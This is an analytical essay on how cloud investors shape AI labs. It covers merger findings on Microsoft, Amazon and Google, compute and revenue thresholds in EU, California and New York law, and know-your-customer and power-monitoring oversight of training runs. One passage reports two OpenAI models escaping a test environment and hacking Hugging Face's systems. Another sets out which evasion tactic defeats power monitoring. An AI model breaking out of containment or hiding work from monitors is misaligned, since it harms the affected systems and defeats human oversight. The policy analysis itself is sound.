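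The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) explains that Google had similar rights to consult and advise. The rights were in a side letter first signed in October 2022, but the CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon. The CMA accepted that such rights could in principle help an investor influence a lab, but noted that other investors in Anthropic had the same or similar rights. It also read a large number of internal documents and found no sign that Google had material influence in some other way.

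The CMA did claim jurisdiction over another 2024 AI deal, in which Microsoft hired a team from the lab Inflection and made related arrangements with the company, but it then cleared the deal. So under UK law, hiring a lab's staff can count as a merger even when investing billions of dollars in a lab does not.

### How a supply contract can create influence

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* explains that an investor without shares can still have material influence if a commercial agreement makes one company economically dependent on the other. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA had spent several years testing the limits of material influence in cases about minority shareholdings. The AI partnerships let it consider when a contract alone could give an investor that influence.

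In the Mistral decision, the CMA asked whether the contract made the lab so dependent on its supplier that the supplier could influence its commercial policy. This is more likely if the contract has an exclusivity clause, which stops the lab from buying elsewhere, or a consent clause, which gives the supplier a say in matters such as how the lab sells its technology.

Suppose one lab buys 10% of its computing from a cloud company and can leave at any time. A second lab must buy all its computing from that company for eight years and needs its permission to license a model to anyone else. The cloud company owns no shares in either lab. It has little influence over the first, but the second has to consider the company's wishes whenever it plans a product, because it has nowhere else to train or run its models. The CMA could find that the cloud company has material influence over the second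 lab. OpenAI's position before 2025 was much closer to the second lab's, and Mistral's was much closer to the first's.

MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* called the test so vague and broad that it could cast suspicion on almost any large technology company's investment in an AI developer, and warned that this could discourage investment in the sector. The complaint about vagueness is fair, since the CMA did not say what percentage of a lab's computing an investor must supply before the lab counts as dependent. But in the four partnership cases so far, the CMA found material influence only once, and in that case Microsoft had accepted that it had such influence.

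The CMA says that an agreement to distribute models through a cloud company's platform could also make a developer dependent on that company. Anthropic can move its computing between clouds more easily than its sales, so if the CMA looked at Anthropic again, the distribution agreements might matter more than the computing contracts.

### What the FTC studied

US authorities have published no comparable decision on whether a cloud investor controls a lab. Instead, in January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information. It used section 6(b) of its founding act, which lets it demand information from companies without suspecting them of breaking the law.

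The FTC asked for the agreements, the reasons for them, and documents on exclusivity and the likely effects on competition. It also asked how much each company influenced its partner's decisions, such as which products to launch, what to charge and whom to hire. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and FTC staff published their report in January 2025.

The staff identified three areas to watch:

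| Area | Concern | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to computing and talent | A cloud company might favour its partner over other labs when chips or engineers are scarce | In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods |
| The cost of switching supplier | Spending commitments, exclusivity and chip-specific software could tie a lab to its investor | OpenAI's public code suggests that it was still moving to Azure 17 months after agreeing to do so |
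| Sensitive information | The investor could use what it learned from a lab to compete with it | One company's document described the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research |

The chip shortage was real, but the staff did not establish that the partnerships caused it or that any cloud company had cut off a rival lab to help its partner. They also said it was unclear whether the situation had changed since 2023. The evidence is stronger for the concern about information, because the documents show that labs passed valuable data and methods to their investors.

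The staff wrote that their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis and did not assess whether anyone had acted illegally. They had information from only five companies. To judge the effect on competition, they would also have needed evidence from others in the market, such as rival labs and customers.

Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported publication but objected to the chapter on areas to watch. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry's future, or even about the partnerships themselves. Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman three days later, advised readers to skip the chapter or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

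Ferguson was right that the study can't show that the partnerships harm competition, but the staff had said much the same. He still wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology companies did not control AI developers in order to weaken competition from them. The commissioners disagreed more about how much to infer from the contracts than about whether the contracts deserved attention.

### Europe, and the inquiries since 2025

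In January 2024 the European Commission said it was checking whether EU merger rules applied to Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that by May the Commission saw no need for a formal investigation, because the partnership fell short of a takeover. In June Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, confirmed that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. She said the Commission would look further at the exclusivity terms under other competition rules.

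EU merger law applies only when an investor gains "decisive influence", a stricter test than the UK's test of material influence. Microsoft could therefore have all the influence the CMA later found and still fall outside the EU's merger rules.

Germany's threshold is lower than the EU's. In November 2023, shortly before Altman's dismissal, the Federal Cartel Office concluded that Microsoft had gained a competitively significant influence over OpenAI in 2019. But Microsoft had not needed to notify the office, because OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany at that time. The office said it could look again if Microsoft's influence grew.

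The UK and Germany faced the same problem. An investor tends to gain influence when a lab is young and short of money, but the lab becomes large enough for merger review only later. By then the time limit may have passed, or the authority may have nothing new to review unless the investor's influence increases again.

Anthropic has outgrown the test that ended Amazon's case. At its third-quarter pace, it would earn about $68 billion a year, and UK sales would need to be only about 0.2% of that to exceed the £100 million threshold. According to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Amazon's and Google's stakes were worth more than $300 billion at the listing price.

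The CMA could reopen either case only if it found that a recent deal had given Amazon or Google material influence for the first time. Size alone would not be enough. If the CMA decided that Amazon had already gained that influence by 2024, it would be too late, as it was with Microsoft.

No authority appears to have opened a new merger review of a major cloud–lab partnership in 2025 or 2026. Regulators have been active elsewhere in the AI industry, as Bologa (2026) noted in December in *AI Antitrust*. The US Justice Department is looking into whether Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The FTC is reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic too, but over risks to consumers (Deutscher, 2026,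 *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*).

Investors may also be structuring their deals to avoid merger review. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, writes that the big technology companies' stakes in labs fall short of control "undoubtedly only because that would actually raise red flags". Consistent with this view, Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI while regulators were examining the partnership. But avoiding scrutiny was not the only reason for these arrangements. Anthropic's founders had their own reasons to sell non-voting shares, and Microsoft had accounting reasons not to want control of OpenAI.

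### Does a merger finding tell us who controls a training run?

A competition authority's view is only limited evidence of who controls a training run, because merger law is about a lab's commercial policy. The CMA defines a company's policy as its behaviour in the marketplace, including its strategic direction and its ability to set and achieve commercial objectives. Some decisions in a training run are much closer to this definition than others.

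Of the decisions a lab makes about a model, release is the closest to commercial policy, because it includes when to launch the model, where to sell it and at what price. A finding that an investor has material influence is therefore reasonable evidence that the investor could affect a release. It doesn't show that the investor could force the lab to release a model the lab considered unsafe.

The CMA found that Microsoft could use computing to put pressure on OpenAI. This finding is indirectly relevant to the decision to start a training run, because a run depends on having enough machines. But the CMA also recorded that OpenAI itself chose its models and research.

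A company's legal level of control over a lab has almost nothing to do with its power to stop a training run. Suppose a lab rents 5% of its computing from a cloud company that owns none of the lab's shares, and trains one model there. The CMA would probably find no material influence, since the lab could easily do without that supplier. Yet the supplier could end that run by switching off the machines. An investor with de facto control but no data centres might have to go through the lab's managers to stop the run.

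Under merger law, it also doesn't matter whether an investor makes a model safer. If one investor insisted on three more months of safety testing and another insisted on skipping the tests, both would be influencing the lab's policy. An authority would then ask how that influence affected competition, and it might clear either investor, since a dangerous model can come from a highly competitive market.

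FTC commissioner Holyoak (2025) wondered in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* whether contracts between these companies might include design requirements that changed the products consumers use. She was concerned about restrictions on free speech, but the same question could apply to safety tests or to the kinds of request a model refuses. The FTC's orders did not specifically request information about either.

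A safety regulator could still learn from how the competition authorities worked. The CMA used its legal powers to obtain internal documents, which showed more influence than OpenAI had at first admitted. It also considered what the lab would lose if it fell out with its supplier, as well as who held votes. But the CMA took almost 15 months to reach its decision on OpenAI, long enough for four training runs of 100 days each. A regulator trying to stop a dangerous run would need to know within days who could stop it.

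## Who must report a training run, and how is its size counted?

Current laws put the reporting duty on the company that trains a model or puts it on the market. A cloud company that only supplies the machines and owns shares in the lab has no duty under these laws. Only the EU requires a company to tell a regulator that a particular model has crossed a compute threshold. California and New York use training compute to decide which companies must publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't require companies to report the amount of compute.

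| Rule | Who has the duty | Size test | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | The provider | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission; assess and reduce serious risks | In force for these models since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | The frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500m of revenue | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
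| New York's RAISE Act | The frontier developer | Same as California | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement from large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Developers and owners of large clusters | More than 10^26 operations, or a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second | Report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

### What the laws ask for

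The EU AI Act places its duties on the *provider*, the company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed for it, and offers it in the EU under its own name. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. The provider can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk if it considers the model just as capable.

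Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a provider should estimate the total compute before a large pre-training run begins. It can use the chips and the running time, as in the first section's example, or the size of the model and the amount of training data. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30%. The run in that example took about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is seven times the EU threshold but below California's and New York's.

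In California, the reporting duty falls on a *frontier developer*. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the definition, which covers anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model with more than 10^26 operations. A company can therefore become a frontier developer on the first day of a run, even if it never releases the model. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

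According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer that reaches only the compute threshold must publish a high-level report on each model. A large developer must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's definitions. A frontier developer must report a serious incident within 72 hours. A large frontier developer must also give the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks of using its models internally, so the state gets some information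 about models the public has not seen.

A large developer must also file a disclosure statement to develop a frontier model in New York. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the company renews it at least every two years. This is the closest either state comes to requiring registration before a training run, but the statement registers the company rather than the run. The state office that receives it can ask for more information, presumably including compute figures.

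Illinois has passed a frontier AI law as well, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### When the owner of the machines would have reported too

The United States came close to requiring reports from cloud companies. President Biden's October 2023 Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations and from companies that owned or acquired very large computing clusters. California later chose the same threshold for models, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out.

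In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make this reporting quarterly. A US company would have had to report if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. It would also have had to report if it had or planned to acquire a cluster with fast internal networking and a top speed of more than 10^20 operations a second. It would take 100,000 of the chips in the invented run to reach that speed.

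Suppose a lab had rented such a cluster from its cloud investor for a run of 10^26 FLOP. At 40% of the cluster's top speed, the run would have taken 29 days. The lab would have reported the run and the cloud company would have reported the cluster, so the government could have checked whether the lab's figure was plausible for that cluster. The cloud company would have had to report the cluster even if the lab reported nothing and the company wanted to protect its investment.

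The proposal had a gap, though. The invented lab's 20,000 chips have a combined top speed of 2 × 10^19 operations a second, so their owner would have had nothing to report, even though the chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the bureau never finalised the rule. Congress has not passed a law requiring developers or cloud companies to report large training runs. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan had released an updated FRONTIER Act in November. It would set a federal floor for AI legislation and add a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. Other members of Congress have proposed overriding state AI laws, which could remove the thresholds in California and New York without replacing them with federal ones.

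### Does the investor's revenue count as the lab's?

The law firm Steptoe says in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* that a lab's affiliates could include its major investors. If that is right, a small lab could become a large frontier developer by selling shares to Amazon.

New York and California both define an *affiliate* as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through others. New York's law does not define "controlling". A court would probably look to US securities law, which defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, through votes, a contract or some other means.

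In Anthropic's case, Amazon's and Google's shares normally carry no votes, the founders and a trust hold the deciding votes, and Amazon does not consolidate Anthropic in its accounts. On these facts, neither Amazon nor Google controls Anthropic, so their revenue would not count as Anthropic's.

Microsoft probably isn't an affiliate of OpenAI either, although the case is closer because the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI. A regulator would have had a stronger argument under the words "a contract or some other means" before 2025, because OpenAI then had to run everything on Azure.

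For a lab inside a larger company, however, the parent's revenue counts, even if the AI business earns little by itself. This applies to Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, and SpaceXAI, which belongs to SpaceX.

The question makes no practical difference for Anthropic and OpenAI, because both easily pass the revenue test on their own. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took less than three days to earn $500 million. The question matters for young labs. For example, a lab might have had revenue of $40 million last year and just received $1 billion of cloud credits for a non-voting 30% stake. The credits are share capital, so they don't count as revenue. The lab then uses some of them to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

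In New York this lab is a frontier developer, but not a large one. When it releases the model, it has to publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses, and it has to report serious incidents. It does not need a published plan for catastrophic risk, a disclosure statement or regular summaries of internal risks. The civil penalties in the text, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, apply only to large developers. If the cloud company held 60% of the votes and nothing else changed, the lab would have all of these duties.

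This is an odd result for a law about dangerous models, but the revenue test does spare companies that can't afford lawyers and safety teams. It works badly for a lab with little revenue and a rich cloud investor, because a lab that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford to write a safety plan. Such labs were rare when the largest models came from companies with big businesses, but credits make them easier to create.

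New York's disclosure statement could at least show the state who a developer's investors are. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must name only owners of 50% or more. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, six weeks before the law takes effect, so it will not have to name Amazon or Google.

OpenAI is still private and would have to name Microsoft, which owns about a quarter of it. It might not have to name Amazon until Amazon pays more of the $50 billion it promised, because the first $15 billion would buy less than 2% of OpenAI at its reported valuation. The New York office will therefore learn more about the owners of a private lab than about those of a public one, even if the public lab depends just as heavily on its investors' computers.

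### When the investor works on the model

A cloud company that does more than invest and supply machines has duties of its own. In the EU, these depend mainly on whose name is on the product. If Microsoft asked OpenAI to develop a model and then sold it in the EU under its own name, Microsoft would be the provider, even if OpenAI's engineers directed every training job. If Microsoft instead built a product such as Copilot on a model that OpenAI already sold, OpenAI would normally remain the model's provider, and Microsoft would be the product's.

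When several organisations develop a model together, the provider under the Commission's guidelines is usually the one that coordinates the work, though the group can also be the provider, depending on the facts. An investor whose engineers join the lab's team for a few months would probably not become a coordinator. It would be more likely to have the duty to report if it chose the design, supplied the data and shared the right to sell the result.

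In New York and California, who must report depends on who trained the model. The lab directs the jobs, so the natural reading is that the lab trains the model. New York's definition of a person includes a joint venture and a "group of persons acting in concert". A lab and an investor that planned a run together could therefore count as one developer under New York's law, in which case they could not avoid the threshold by splitting the work.

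The rules are less clear when one company trains a model and another then modifies it. Suppose a lab trains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and licenses the weights to its investor, which then uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning to make its own version. Under the state definitions, compute for later changes is added to compute for the original run, so the investor's version took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and is a frontier model. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model, and neither the lab nor the investor has used that many.

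On a literal reading, the model would be a frontier model without a frontier developer. A court might avoid this by treating the original run as compute the investor used, since the investor could not have made its version without that run. A New York court might also find that the two companies acted in concert. Neither outcome is certain, and a careful lawyer could advise the investor that it had no duties.

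The EU has a clearer rule for this case. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training. A third of 7 × 10^25 is about 2.3 × 10^25, so the investor's 4 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold.

The EU rule can favor an investor that knows how much compute the original model took. If the company making the changes can't find out that figure, the guidelines replace it with the 10^25 threshold, which puts the cutoff for the changes at a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An investor that used 10^25 FLOP for its changes would not be a provider if it knew that the original took 7 × 10^25, but a company without access to that figure would be. Cloud investors often have rights to technical information, and in such a case those rights would spare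 them a duty that an outsider doing the same work would have.

### What a run of 10^26 FLOP costs

Some proposed laws added a cost threshold to the compute threshold. A lab's cloud bill is a poor measure of cost when the cloud company also owns part of the lab, because the two companies can set the price of computing and the size of the investment together.

The chips in the hypothetical run each perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $139 million, well above a $100 million threshold. A 40% discount lowers the cost to $83 million, which is below the threshold.

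| Market price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP at the market price | Bill after a 40% discount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1.40 | $97m | $58m |
| $2.00 | $139m | $83m |
| $2.50 | $174m | $104m |
| $4.00 | $278m | $167m |

The two columns fall on different sides of $100 million whenever the market price is between $1.44 and $2.40 an hour. In 2025, specialist cloud companies commonly rented out Nvidia's H100, a chip of about this speed, for $2 to $3 an hour. A discount as large as the table's could therefore have determined whether a run of 10^26 FLOP was covered.

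Credits make the price even less meaningful. Suppose the cloud investor wants to trade 69 million chip-hours for a fixed number of the lab's shares. It can provide $139 million in credits and charge $2 an hour, or provide $83 million and charge $1.20. Either way, the lab receives the same computing and the investor receives the same shares. Fair-value accounting only loosely limits the choice of price, because a young lab's shares have no market price.

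A run may also add nothing to a lab's cloud bill if the lab has committed to spend a minimum amount and has not yet reached it. A company that trains on its own machines has no cloud bill.

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have calculated the cost of a training run from market prices, regardless of what the developer actually paid. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, at average market prices for cloud computing when training began. The same method applied to fine-tuning a covered model, with a threshold of $10 million. New York's original RAISE text also calculated compute costs from average published prices.

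If a training run's cost is counted at market prices, discounts, credits and purchase commitments don't affect whether the law applies. A lab can work out before starting a run whether the law will cover it, and a regulator can check the calculation without seeing the contract. This helps when companies black out their prices, as Anthropic did in the exhibits it filed.

But the developer would have made the estimate itself, the estimate would have had to be reasonable, and a market price can be hard to find. Several companies rent out Nvidia's chips, so an average price is meaningful. Amazon's Trainium chips come mainly from Amazon, so their market price is largely whatever Amazon advertises. If Anthropic trained a model on Trainium, the prices advertised by Amazon, its investor, would help determine whether the model was covered. A regulator could use the price of equivalent Nvidia capacity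 instead, but it would first have to decide what was equivalent.

Market prices also change. A new chip that does twice the work for the same rent halves the cost of a run. Once the amount of computing the old chip does in an hour costs less than $1.44, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs less than $100 million even without a discount. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar amounts with inflation each year, so its cost threshold would have risen while computing became cheaper. The drafters may have wanted this, since it would gradually have exempted universities and small companies, but it would also have exempted cheap models that were just as dangerous as expensive ones.

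Under the first version of New York's RAISE Act, a company was a large developer if it had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act New Compliance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. The 2026 amendment replaced that spending test with the $500 million revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms. The invented lab with $1 billion of credits isn't a large developer under the new test, but it would have been under the old one, because its run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would have cost $167 million at $2 an hour.

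Revenue is easier to audit than compute costs, but a cloud investor can affect that figure too. Suppose customers spend $600 million on a lab's models through the investor's marketplace, and the investor keeps $120 million. If the lab records the whole $600 million as revenue and the $120 million as an expense, it is above the threshold. If it records only the $480 million it receives, it is below. The correct treatment depends on whether the lab or the investor is selling to the customer, which depends on the terms of the marketplace contract. The law's term "gross revenues" favours the larger figure, but it does not settle who made the sale.

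### One model, two clouds

Suppose a lab pre-trains a model on one company's cloud, using 6 × 10^25 FLOP, then copies the weights to another company's cloud for reinforcement learning, which takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the model is above the threshold in California and New York, but neither cloud company has seen a run larger than 60% of that threshold.

The thresholds themselves cover this case, because the EU, California and New York all count later training together with the original run and put the duty on the developer, which knows about both. But the lab's total is hard to check. Neither cloud company can confirm or refute it from its own records, and a regulator would have to collect figures from both companies and know that they concerned the same model.

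This can happen even if a lab isn't trying to hide anything. Anthropic, for example, pools chips from several suppliers. It might do pre-training where it can get the largest cluster and reinforcement learning, which is easier to spread out, wherever chips are available.

A cloud investor with engineers at the lab could learn about training on a rival's machines, but no reporting threshold requires it to disclose this. Separate know-your-customer rules cover what cloud providers must find out about their customers.

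Even a run on a single cloud is hard to measure from outside. The cloud company's meter records chip-hours rather than operations. If a lab uses 50 million chip-hours and each chip has a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, the total is 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% of top speed and 9 × 10^25 at 50%. The meter also doesn't separate hours spent on the final model from hours spent on abandoned experiments or answering customers' questions.

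Reinforcement learning makes the count even less certain. The model produces many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the lab adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts can take most of the computing. The state laws count "computing for" reinforcement learning, which should include the attempts, but a lab could argue that only the adjustments are training. If 4 × 10^25 of the 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the example went into attempts, excluding them would reduce the model's total from 1.1 × 10^26 to 7 × 10^25.

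A run's legal size also depends on the precision of its numbers, because chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers and the laws count every operation equally. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on LessWrong, notes that older Nvidia chips do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. For Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, he puts the ratio at 4.4. Two runs on the same Rubin machines for the same number of days could therefore differ more than fourfold in legal size, and the smaller run might well produce the better model.

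A model can also cross the threshold long after its first release. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably continue pre-training their existing models. Suppose the first version of a model takes 7 × 10^25 FLOP and each of the next two versions adds 2 × 10^25. The third version brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and becomes a frontier model, though its own training run used only a fifth of the threshold. To count the total correctly, a lab has to keep compute records for the whole family of models, including work done on the hardware of suppliers it no longer uses.

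### Models below the threshold

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, as Kaplan disclosed in December, so much of this may not matter for them. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN. So Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving out that stage of training.

Those models are therefore not frontier models under California's or New York's law, even though some advanced the frontier of what AI can do. California does not require Anthropic to publish a report when it releases one. Anthropic remains a frontier developer if it has trained even one larger model, as Nesov guesses it has with Mythos and Fable. If it had not, SB 53 would impose no duties on it, even though it was worth $1.3 trillion when it listed. In the EU, a model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train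 would still be at five times the threshold.

Nesov's estimates show how hard it is for outsiders to check such figures. Before the disclosure, he guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit numbers, on the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips. He now thinks the training may have used half as many chips and 16-bit numbers. A regulator that relied on public estimates would have put these models on the wrong side of the threshold.

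The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that McCandlish argued that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms, not just more computing, and that a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models.

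McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other labs, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He concedes that Anthropic can't see its rivals' training figures, so nobody can test this. Still, a company's request for a rule is better evidence when the rule would cover more of its own models than when it would cover only its competitors'.

According to IT之家, McCandlish also cited the Hugging Face incident, saying that reliance on the compute threshold had left it outside the rules. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, taking 17,600 hacking actions in about four days. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the attack.

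A lower threshold might still not have covered the attack. The committee says SB 53 requires reports of incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion of damage, and the committee's account of the attack mentions none of these. New York's definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the models exploited a software flaw and deceived nobody. To be sure of covering a similar attack, a state would have to change the definition of an incident as well as the model-size threshold.

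If the threshold were lowered to 10^25, a run large enough to cross it would cost about $14 million at $2 a chip-hour. Adding a $100 million cost threshold would therefore exempt almost every model that the lower threshold was meant to cover. A cloud investor's $1 billion of credits would pay for about 72 runs of that size. Many more labs could become frontier developers without much revenue, and the affiliate test would then determine the duties of far more companies than it does today.

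Better algorithms would eventually let labs train the same models with less compute than the new threshold. Nesov guesses that methods that became available in 2026 can achieve the same result with about a third of the compute. If labs repeated that gain every year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 in about two years, so a threshold lowered by a factor of ten would stop covering the same models after roughly two years. AI systems now do some of the research on algorithms, and McCandlish expects that to speed up progress even if training runs don't get much bigger.

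Nesov doubts that the news is as bad for compute-based rules as backslashN feared. How bad it is depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, a lab with the new methods would still need about 10^26 to match it, and more to match its successors. The current threshold would then still cover the most capable models for a while, though with almost no margin. Both numbers are guesses by someone outside the company.

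California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the state's definitions. It has to consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, how early a developer can know that it is covered, and whether anyone else can verify this. The present compute threshold lets a developer know early, because a lab plans a run's size in advance. But the size is hard for anyone else to verify, as the examples of the two clouds and the redacted contract show.

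*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the choice of which companies to cover will affect how California manages risk for years. The state may come to rely less on thresholds. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California, recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing both during training and before release. If the legislature adopted these recommendations, a lab using an investor's credits for a 9 × 10^25 FLOP training run would have to let an independent tester examine its model during the run.

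## Can a cloud company vet a customer it partly owns?

No US law in force requires a cloud company to find out what an American lab is training, whether or not the company owns part of the lab. Since at least 2023, researchers have proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules that would require this. A cloud investor could handle the routine steps of vetting at least as well as any other provider, but it is less likely to report a suspicion or refuse an order, because either could damage its investment.

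### From the order to the refusal

The idea comes from banking, where banks must establish who their customers are and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted those duties for companies that rent out AI chips. Their scheme would apply only above a threshold of total operations, which they suggested setting at about the compute used to train GPT-4. If the invented lab ordered enough chips to cross that threshold, its cloud company would take roughly these steps:

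1. It collects the lab's name, proof of incorporation, tax number and lists of directors and senior managers, and checks them against government registries. It also identifies the *beneficial owners*, the people who own at least 25% of the lab or have substantial control over it.
2. It asks what the lab wants the chips for, in general terms, and whether the lab will sublet any of them.
3. It watches for changes, such as a much larger order, or activity that looks like training from a customer that said it would only run finished models.
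4. It reports customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs include close ties to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, and a request for far more computing than leading models need.
5. It keeps records of the computing it supplied or denied.
6. It refuses or suspends service if the law bars the customer, or if the customer lacks safeguards that the law requires.

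*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger role for cloud companies. A provider could withhold chips until a lab proved that it had told the government about a large run, then check the lab's usage against its statements. If something looked wrong, the provider could slow the work or reduce the number of chips before cutting the lab off. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would also have regulators inspect the cloud companies' customer records and usage logs.

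Some of these checks are almost meaningless when the cloud company supplies the credits. It doesn't need to ask where that funding comes from. The ownership check wouldn't reveal its conflict of interest, because a beneficial owner must be a human being. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic, but Amazon is a company, and its stake is below the 25% threshold anyway. The cloud company could complete the form correctly without disclosing that it owns part of the customer.

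Heim and colleagues considered providers that are closely linked to a lab or part of the same company. They want the duties to apply there too, so that a lab can't escape them by calling its usage internal.

### What the provider can see

| Information | Does the cloud company have it? | What it reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips reserved and hours used | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer could have used |
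| Network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Which machines are working on the same job |
| Power use | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the chips are busy, and often whether they are training |
| How hard each chip is working | Some companies collect it | A closer estimate of the operations performed |
| Code, model and training data | Normally not | What the lab is building |
| Purpose | Only what the customer says | Why the lab is building it |

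A customer can hardly falsify the chip-hours on its bill, though it can give a false name or address. But chip-hours give only an upper limit on the number of operations, about 1.7 × 10^26 for the invented run. A cloud company with only the bill would have to flag the run as possibly above 10^26 operations. To rule that out, it would need data from the chips or the lab's own figures.

Recognising the type of work is harder. Heim and colleagues cite software that identified AI workloads of ten model types with 95% accuracy, using data from more than 3,000 jobs. But researchers had run most of those jobs themselves under controlled conditions. At a 5% error rate, a provider that checked 1,000 large jobs a year would misjudge about 50, which may be too many when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

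Power meters may do better. Training repeats the same cycle of calculations, which produces a rhythm in a data centre's power use. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported finding no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms. Kimpson, Baker and Graham supplied figures in October in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). In simulations, their method caught at least 96% of training runs that an operator had declared to be ordinary use of finished models, with false alarms 1% of the time.

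They also tested eight ways of hiding a run. The only one that worked was varying the amount of work in each cycle wildly. It concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model this way took 93% to 267% more compute. At the low end, the invented lab's $120 million run would cost about $232 million.

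The method is designed for cases where nobody trusts the operator, so it could also help a regulator who doubts a cloud investor's reports. But it can't identify the model, because a coding assistant and a system for attacking power stations could produce the same rhythm. Telling them apart would require the lab's code, data or test results.

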